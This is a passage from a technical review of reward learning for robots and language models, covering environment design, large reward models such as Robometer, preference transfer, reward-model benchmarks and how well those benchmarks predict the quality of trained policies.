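| Random trajectories, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Policy for the average reward, one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in correlation was statistically significant except against random environments in the table task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. Their ratings suggest that informative questions can also be easy to answer, since routes that are best for different goals tend to look clearly different.

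However, the researchers told participants what to prefer: the robot should avoid passing over electronics at the table and avoid asphalt on the streets. The study therefore tested whether people could convey a given goal in six answers. The researchers also scored participants against exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass, although the instructions described the goal only in words. Some of the error in the delivery task could come from people who followed the instructions but weighed grass and distance differently.

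A learned reward can also correlate highly with the true reward and still contain a mistake that matters in a new environment. In the delivery task, the true weights were −1 for distance, −0.1 for paved surfaces and concrete, −2 for grass and −5 for asphalt. If the features varied independently and by equal amounts, a learned reward that ignored grass but had every other weight right would have a correlation of 0.93. Given a choice between 3 units of grass and 5 units of paved path, an agent using that reward would take the grass. The true returns are −9 for the grass and −5.5 for the paved path, so the regret would be 3.5.

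### Regret on unfamiliar maps

The 2026 paper does not report regret in held-out environments, but an earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), does. It used 15-by-15 grids with four kinds of terrain, and street maps. In the grid task, the program started from one map, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on three others. In the street task, the program's questions covered small networks with 9 junctions, and the test used real street data covering a radius of 500 metres. The table gives the average loss of true reward on the test maps, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

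| Method | Environments in the questions | Loss on grids | Loss on street maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | Designed | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| CRED without environment design | One | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Random trajectories | One | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average reward | One | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Policy for the average reward, with environment design | Designed | 4.77% | 3.49% |

The first two rows are the most direct test of environments against labels. Both methods choose trajectories in the same way and use the same number of questions, but only the first can change the environment. Redesigning the environment cut the loss by 85% on the grids and by more than 99% on the street maps.

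The last two rows show that this benefit depends on which trajectories people see. When people saw variations on the policy for the average reward, designing the environments helped only a little on the grids and hurt on the street maps. These variations mostly follow one guess about the reward, so they may not show the alternatives that a new environment makes possible.

The results varied a lot between users and sampled rewards. On the grids, the standard deviation of the loss was 6.58 percentage points for CRED and 13.49 for the best baseline. CRED's advantage there was statistically significant, but the paper marks no significant difference in loss on the street maps, where several methods had very little loss.

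The real streets were also far larger than those in the questions, with distances up to 405 in the test but only up to 5 in training. This difference is a hard test for a neural network, which might extrapolate badly, but a much easier one for a weighted sum, because a correct weight per metre applies at any distance. Tung and colleagues state that the robot knows the relevant features and that the true reward applies in every environment, so the tests included no unforeseen terrain like the lava in Lavaland.

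### Several kinds of feedback and a neural reward

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a posterior over a neural reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and another estimates the value of acting well afterwards. Training adjusts both networks to make all the feedback probable at once. This doesn't require a weighted sum, so nobody has to decide how much a rating should count relative to a demonstration.

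Their model of a stop is softer than Larian and colleagues'. The person may intervene at any step, and the chance of this grows with the agent's accumulated mistakes:

P(stop at step t, if not before) = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

The shortfall measures how much worse the agent's actions have been than the best available ones, and earlier mistakes can count for less. The number λ measures how strict the person is. With λ = 0.1, a shortfall of 4 gives a 33% chance of a stop. A late or missing stop therefore makes a reward less probable but doesn't rule it out.

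On several simulated tasks, Baur and colleagues found that rewards inferred from several kinds of feedback did better than rewards inferred from one kind, and led to policies that performed better when the environment changed. But the program doesn't choose where to collect feedback, so feedback from the park where grass and gravel always appear together still wouldn't determine the separate value of each.

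## Reward models trained on many tasks, for robots and language models

Tung and colleagues' program designs environments so that a few weights can be inferred from a few comparisons. A cruder way to get varied evidence is to collect a huge amount of it. Each reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 learned one task from one agent's clips. If learned rewards work only in familiar settings because their training data is this narrow, a single model trained on many tasks, rooms and robots might also give sensible rewards in new settings.

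Robometer, a robot reward model released in March 2026, is the strongest case for this idea. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*ROBOMETER*, 2026) trained it on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects. It takes a video and a written instruction and outputs a reward for each frame.

### Progress, success and comparisons

Robometer starts from a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, which had already learned to connect words such as "drawer" with what a picture shows. Liang and colleagues added three outputs. The first estimates progress at each frame, from 0 to 1, and serves as the reward. The second estimates whether the task is complete. The third compares two videos and estimates which one carries out the instruction better.

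The progress targets come from successful demonstrations. Frame t of a demonstration with T frames has the target t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This rule requires no manual labeling, but it doesn't suit failed attempts, because a robot that lifts a cup, drops it and starts again has not made steady progress. Labeling every frame of such attempts by hand would be slow. Earlier general-purpose reward models for robots relied on progress labels alone, so they could make little use of failed attempts.

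Comparisons solve this problem because a success is better than a failure at the same task, however much progress the failure made. A program builds pairs of videos in three ways:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and keeps only one of the instructions. The matching video wins, and every frame of the other has a progress target of 0.
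- It plays part of a successful video backwards. The original wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

Pairing recordings with instructions for other tasks helps with the kind of error in which a robot learned to value a doorway because it always led to a table. If every recording of a gripper closing around a cup ended in success, a model could learn to reward grasping in general. Training it on the same recording with the instruction "close the drawer" and a target of 0 discourages this.

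In the 2017 method, people's choices directly constrained the summed rewards. Robometer's comparison output is separate from its progress output, so comparisons affect the reward only through the layers the two outputs share. The video that wins the comparison can still have a lower progress score. The labels also record which attempt succeeded rather than a person's choice between the two.

The data set contains 1,059,370 recordings of 21 kinds of robot. Only about 140,000 recordings come from sources that include failed attempts, and nearly three-quarters of those are simulations.

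### Results in unseen scenes

For their main test, Liang and colleagues collected several hundred new recordings at three universities. The recordings show different kinds of robot and human hands, three of which were missing from Robometer's training data.

The table gives two scores. The first is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The second measures how well the final rewards rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. This second score uses the same formula as Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. RoboReward is a rival model trained on about 45,000 recordings.

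| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer without comparisons | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Full Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Full data, but no pre-trained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The correlation with time is a weak test, because a reward that simply increased with time would get a perfect score. This correlation hardly changes when Liang and colleagues add comparisons and failed attempts, while the ranking score doubles. Ranking matters more for training, since an agent that is still learning mostly fails. A ranking score of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties.

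The last row shows that training on the same million recordings without the vision-language model produced rankings no better than chance. Much of Robometer's ability to handle new scenes therefore comes from general knowledge of images and language.

Data from the target setting still helps a lot. Robometer's ranking score on a separate collection of robot failures rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after extra training on examples from that collection.

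### Training robots on Robometer's reward

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to improve a robot arm whose general-purpose policy succeeded at a task 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded 85% of the time with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it succeeded 70% of the time with Robometer's reward and 20% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

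Each percentage comes from 20 trials. The difference on the simpler task, 17 successes against 11, could be chance. The difference on the two-stage task, 14 against 4, is much harder to explain by chance. In another experiment, a type of robot absent from Robometer's data learned from a mixture of good and poor recordings. With Robometer, its success rate was 2.4 times that with the best alternative, averaged over two tasks.

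These results are correlations, rankings and success rates, not measurements of regret. A success rate does put an upper limit on regret if the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. No policy can then earn more than 1 on average, so a policy that succeeds 85% of the time has a regret of at most about 0.15, allowing for sampling error.

However, this limit applies to the policy the team trained, while test regret concerns the policy optimal for the learned reward. The training method only steered a fixed, existing policy, so the arm could make only movements that this policy could already produce. An agent that starts from scratch has more freedom to find mistakes in the reward, as the relearning experiments showed.

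Liang and colleagues did train agents from scratch in simulation, using a smaller version of Robometer trained on related simulated tasks. On two new tasks, agents needed a quarter to a half as much practice with Robometer's reward as with a signal that only marked success. The simulator detects when a task has succeeded, so the team could have calculated regret. They instead chose tasks that agents eventually master with the success signal, and compared how quickly the agents learned.

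Measuring success also leaves out how the robot did the job. Robometer works from video, so it may not detect a crushing grip until the damage is visible. Liang and colleagues note that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states.

### Prompting a general model instead

In *D&A* (November 2026), Memmel, Yin and colleagues raised the question of whether reward models need robot data at all by using general vision-language models without further training. Asking such a model directly for rewards worked badly because it tended to treat the robot's behavior as successful. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and described the task as unfolding it, the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

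Their method separates description from judgement. One call to the model describes what happens in the video without being given the task. Another call takes that description and the instruction, writes down what success would look like, and scores the robot's progress against that. With Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model, the method roughly matched Robometer. With GPT-6 Astra, it beat all seven rival methods on three benchmarks, including Liang and colleagues' own test of unseen scenes.

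Memmel and colleagues also trained real robots. On two tasks with a two-armed robot, Robometer gave similar rewards to good and poor movements, and policies trained with the new method succeeded more often. Robometer's broad training therefore did not make it work well on every new robot and task.

Using a progress score directly as the reward can encourage a robot to stall. If the robot collects its score at every step and the attempt ends on success, waiting for 100 steps at 0.9 earns 90, far more than finishing quickly. When the robot learned from recordings, Memmel and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the change in progress, which is zero while the robot waits. When it practised on its own, they used the score itself.

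### Separating context from preference

A progress score leaves out most of what people want besides finishing the task. Two demonstrations of fetching a cup of coffee both end with a score of 1, even if one robot carried the coffee over a laptop. Some researchers build more structure into the reward to learn such preferences and apply them in new situations.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use the example of a robot working near a stove. When the stove is off, its distance from the robot doesn't matter. When the stove is hot, it does. A conventional method might learn a new reward for each case, although the person's concern for safety hasn't changed. They therefore write the reward as

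R(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

where each φ′ is a "calibrated feature". It takes an ordinary feature, such as closeness to the stove, and adjusts it for the rest of the state, such as the stove's temperature. The weights θ express what the person cares about.

Suppose the calibrated feature is closeness multiplied by heat, and the robot's direct route has a closeness of 0.5. When the heat is 1, the route's penalty is five points for a cautious person with a weight of −10 and one point for a hurried person with a weight of −2. If a detour has a penalty of three points, only the cautious person prefers it. When the heat is 0, neither person does. Once the robot has learned the feature, it needs only new weights to adapt to a new person.

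To teach a feature, such as keeping a safe distance from the stove, the person looks at two states and picks the one that satisfies it better. Ordinary comparisons then determine the features' weights. In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, after an equal number of questions in an earlier training phase. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. Accuracy here means how often the reward ranked two states correctly, not regret.

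Twelve people also taught the robot how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person. Six wanted roughly the same thing, while the other six wanted five different variations. More data from other people would not show which variation a new user prefers. The method requires someone to supply the basic features, and in simulation it sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for example when the stove was off.

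### Inferring the intent behind a demonstration

New objects are a harder problem, because the reward may have no feature for them. *GIFT* reuses an old reward by having a language model match new states to familiar ones. The language model first compares a person's demonstrations with the behaviour of a simple controller, such as one that takes the shortest path, and writes a sentence about what the person seems to want. If the person packed a paintbrush, the sentence might be "pack art supplies".

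When the robot later finds modelling clay and a toothbrush, the language model uses that sentence to match the clay to the paintbrush and mark the toothbrush as irrelevant. The old reward then scores packing the clay as it would score packing a paintbrush. Matching objects by appearance or name would make mistakes here, because a scrubbing brush looks more like a paintbrush than clay does, and the word "toothbrush" is more similar to "paintbrush" than "clay" is.

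The tests used four simulated tasks and more than 50 unfamiliar objects. The rewards predicted which trajectory the person would prefer more accurately than the next best method did, by 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. Tests with a physical robot arm gave similar results.

But the paintbrush could also mean "set aside painting supplies", which would exclude the clay. GIFT uses a single sentence to describe the intent, whereas a posterior over several possible intents would include both readings and could prompt the robot to ask. The method can't yet leave an object unmatched when the match is uncertain.

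### Transferring comparisons between robots

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses people's comparisons between clips from old tasks to teach a new task, even on a different robot. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the difference between two lists represents the comparison. The network is trained so that these differences have similar statistics in every old task but still predict which clip the person chose. Approaching an object efficiently should then be represented in much the same way whether the robot is opening a door or closing a window.

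In the new task, nobody compares any clips. The program takes pairs of clips from the agent's practice and matches them to labelled pairs from the old tasks using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points. Two pairs match well if each has a similar position relative to the rest of its own set. The labelled pairs then vote on which new clip is better, and the label counts for

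weight = share of the vote for the winning label × exp(−error / typical error)

where the error measures how poorly a network trained on the old comparisons can reconstruct the new one. If 80% of the vote goes to one clip and the error is typical, the weight is 0.29. If the error is three times the typical value, the weight falls to 0.04, so comparisons unlike any in the old tasks hardly affect the reward.

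With 100 human comparisons for each old task, agents did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes better. Switching between robots in two simulators lowered performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Policies trained in simulation also controlled a physical arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With an earlier transfer method, the arm succeeded in 2 of 10 stacking trials and 1 of 10 container trials.

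The comparison with agents trained on the true reward comes closer to measuring regret than most results for these methods. But as in PointMaze, beating those agents shows only that their policies were not the best possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own agents benefited from starting with a partly trained reward model. That model also kept changing during the new task, so the experiment did not test a frozen reward. Transfer could still fail if the new task depends on something that made no difference in any of the old ones, such as whether a cup is full.

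### New prompts for language models

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and each piece of text it adds is an action. Every action extends the text, so the dynamics stay the same and a new environment means a new kind of prompt. A new policy can cause similar problems, because it may write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished and written by people using real chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The table shows the highest-scoring model, which has 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one.

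| Domain | Highest-scoring model (8 billion) | Larger model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 86.2 |

A reward model can have a good average score and still do poorly in one domain. Both models do well on safety but much worse on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

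The same 8-billion-parameter model did less well on *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether a reward model adapts to preferences stated in the prompt. For example, someone who wants the legal meaning of armed robbery needs a terse definition, but a chatty explanation is better for a workshop for teenagers. The model was right in 68% of paired comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A related model that had scored six points lower on RewardBench 2 did slightly better, at 70%, so the ranking of reward models depends on which prompts the test contains.

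Training on more domains doesn't always help either. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways of training reward models that write out their reasoning. Training on three domains together lowered accuracy on ordinary chat, which was not one of the three, from 59.4% to 58.1%. Training a specialist for each domain and then combining their skills in one model raised it to 61.0%. But on one test of creative writing, the jointly trained model scored higher, at 67.7% against 65.0%.

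### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly because it affects the resulting policy. One simple use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well. This makes sense because the benchmark tests nearly the same task, choosing among a few ordinary answers.

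The scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Even with a high-scoring reward model, results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply using the reward model with the highest score.

Other studies found larger discrepancies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. In *R-Align* (2026), researchers trained the same language model with each of two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving. The other got much worse at general questions, science, programming and following instructions.

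Even training that helps on one set of prompts can do harm on another. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports results for one language model trained with seven different reward models. All seven raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, four of them lowered it:

| Reward model used for training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
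|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion parameters | 51.7 | 37.3 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 50.6 | 39.2 |
| WorldPM, 72 billion parameters | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| POLAR, 7 billion parameters | 72.3 | 62.0 |

POLAR, the paper's proposed method, first trains the reward model to tell the outputs of different policies apart. It did far better than the larger models, so size alone does not explain these results. Size did help in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), where a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer and longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. But that paper also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

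These failures fit the earlier result that a small average error can allow a large regret. Benchmarks could better predict how well reward models work in training, but progress is limited so far. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two older tests.

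### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose DIAL, a method for domains that have no labelled comparisons of answers. It needs labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers. One output uses these numbers to calculate the reward, and another, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart. Training adjusts the language model so that the critic can't distinguish the domains but the reward still predicts the preferences in the source domain.

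The idea is that the reward can't rely on features specific to English if the numbers no longer reveal the language. Wu and Choudhury support it with the bound

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

where W measures the distance between the two domains' answers, and K limits how quickly the reward can change from one answer to a similar one.

They tested four kinds of transfer. The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives a rank correlation with people's marks.

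| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Clean text to noisy text | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a large data set | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to full essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL made up the whole difference when the target was a translation of the same kind of text, but little of it when the target was essays, where one of the simpler methods did about as well. A good essay has qualities that a short argument can't show, such as a sensible overall structure, and training the reward model to represent the two kinds of text similarly doesn't teach it to judge those qualities.

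Matching the domains can do harm. If half of the source answers are good but 90% of the target answers are, the language model has to represent many good target answers as if they were bad to make the two sets look alike. The bound also applies to errors in comparisons, so it doesn't limit the trained policy's regret.

### How much scale can replace

Large-scale training has largely replaced explicit inference for one part of the problem, recognising from video whether a robot has done what an instruction asks. The inference methods in earlier sections needed a short list of features or a small environment, while Robometer and the method of Memmel and colleagues work from camera images in unfamiliar rooms. Varied data also helps separate features that occur together by accident. If grass and gravel always appear together in one park, recordings from a thousand other parks will probably show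 one without the other.

But more data helps only if it contains the distinction the reward model is missing. A million successful demonstrations with the same progress target don't show how much extra time someone would accept to keep coffee away from a laptop. This preference may also differ between users, as it did for the sharp utensils. Learning a user's preference requires evidence from that user, and structured methods such as calibrated features reduce the amount of evidence needed.

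These large models also leave out most of the uncertainty that a posterior would provide. Robometer calculates probabilities for ten levels of progress but uses only the average level as the reward. A frame that is equally likely to show no progress or a finished task therefore gets about the same reward as one that certainly shows a half-finished task, and a cautious planner would need to distinguish the two. Even the full set of probabilities would describe uncertainty about the robot's progress, not about what the person wants.

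### When there is no true reward

Researchers often can't check these limits by measuring regret, because that requires a true reward. A simulator can supply one, at least for success, and a mathematics problem with a known answer can supply one for correctness. For a physical robot, researchers can count successes, but nobody has a formula that also covers spills, wear and the comfort of people nearby. Open-ended conversation has no agreed definition of success.

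Researchers then use substitutes. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) reports ranking accuracies for its robot reward model in simulation, but on the physical robot the researchers could only inspect its predictions by eye. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses Robometer itself as an "oracle", an upper limit for judging the paper's own reward. It also checks the reward models against true success labels from about 40,000 simulated attempts, which are available only because the simulator provides them.

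For language models, the usual substitute is a judgement by people or another language model. These judgements can show that one policy is better than another, but not how far either falls short of the best possible policy. If both the judge and the reward model give long answers higher scores, training can raise both scores while the answers get worse.
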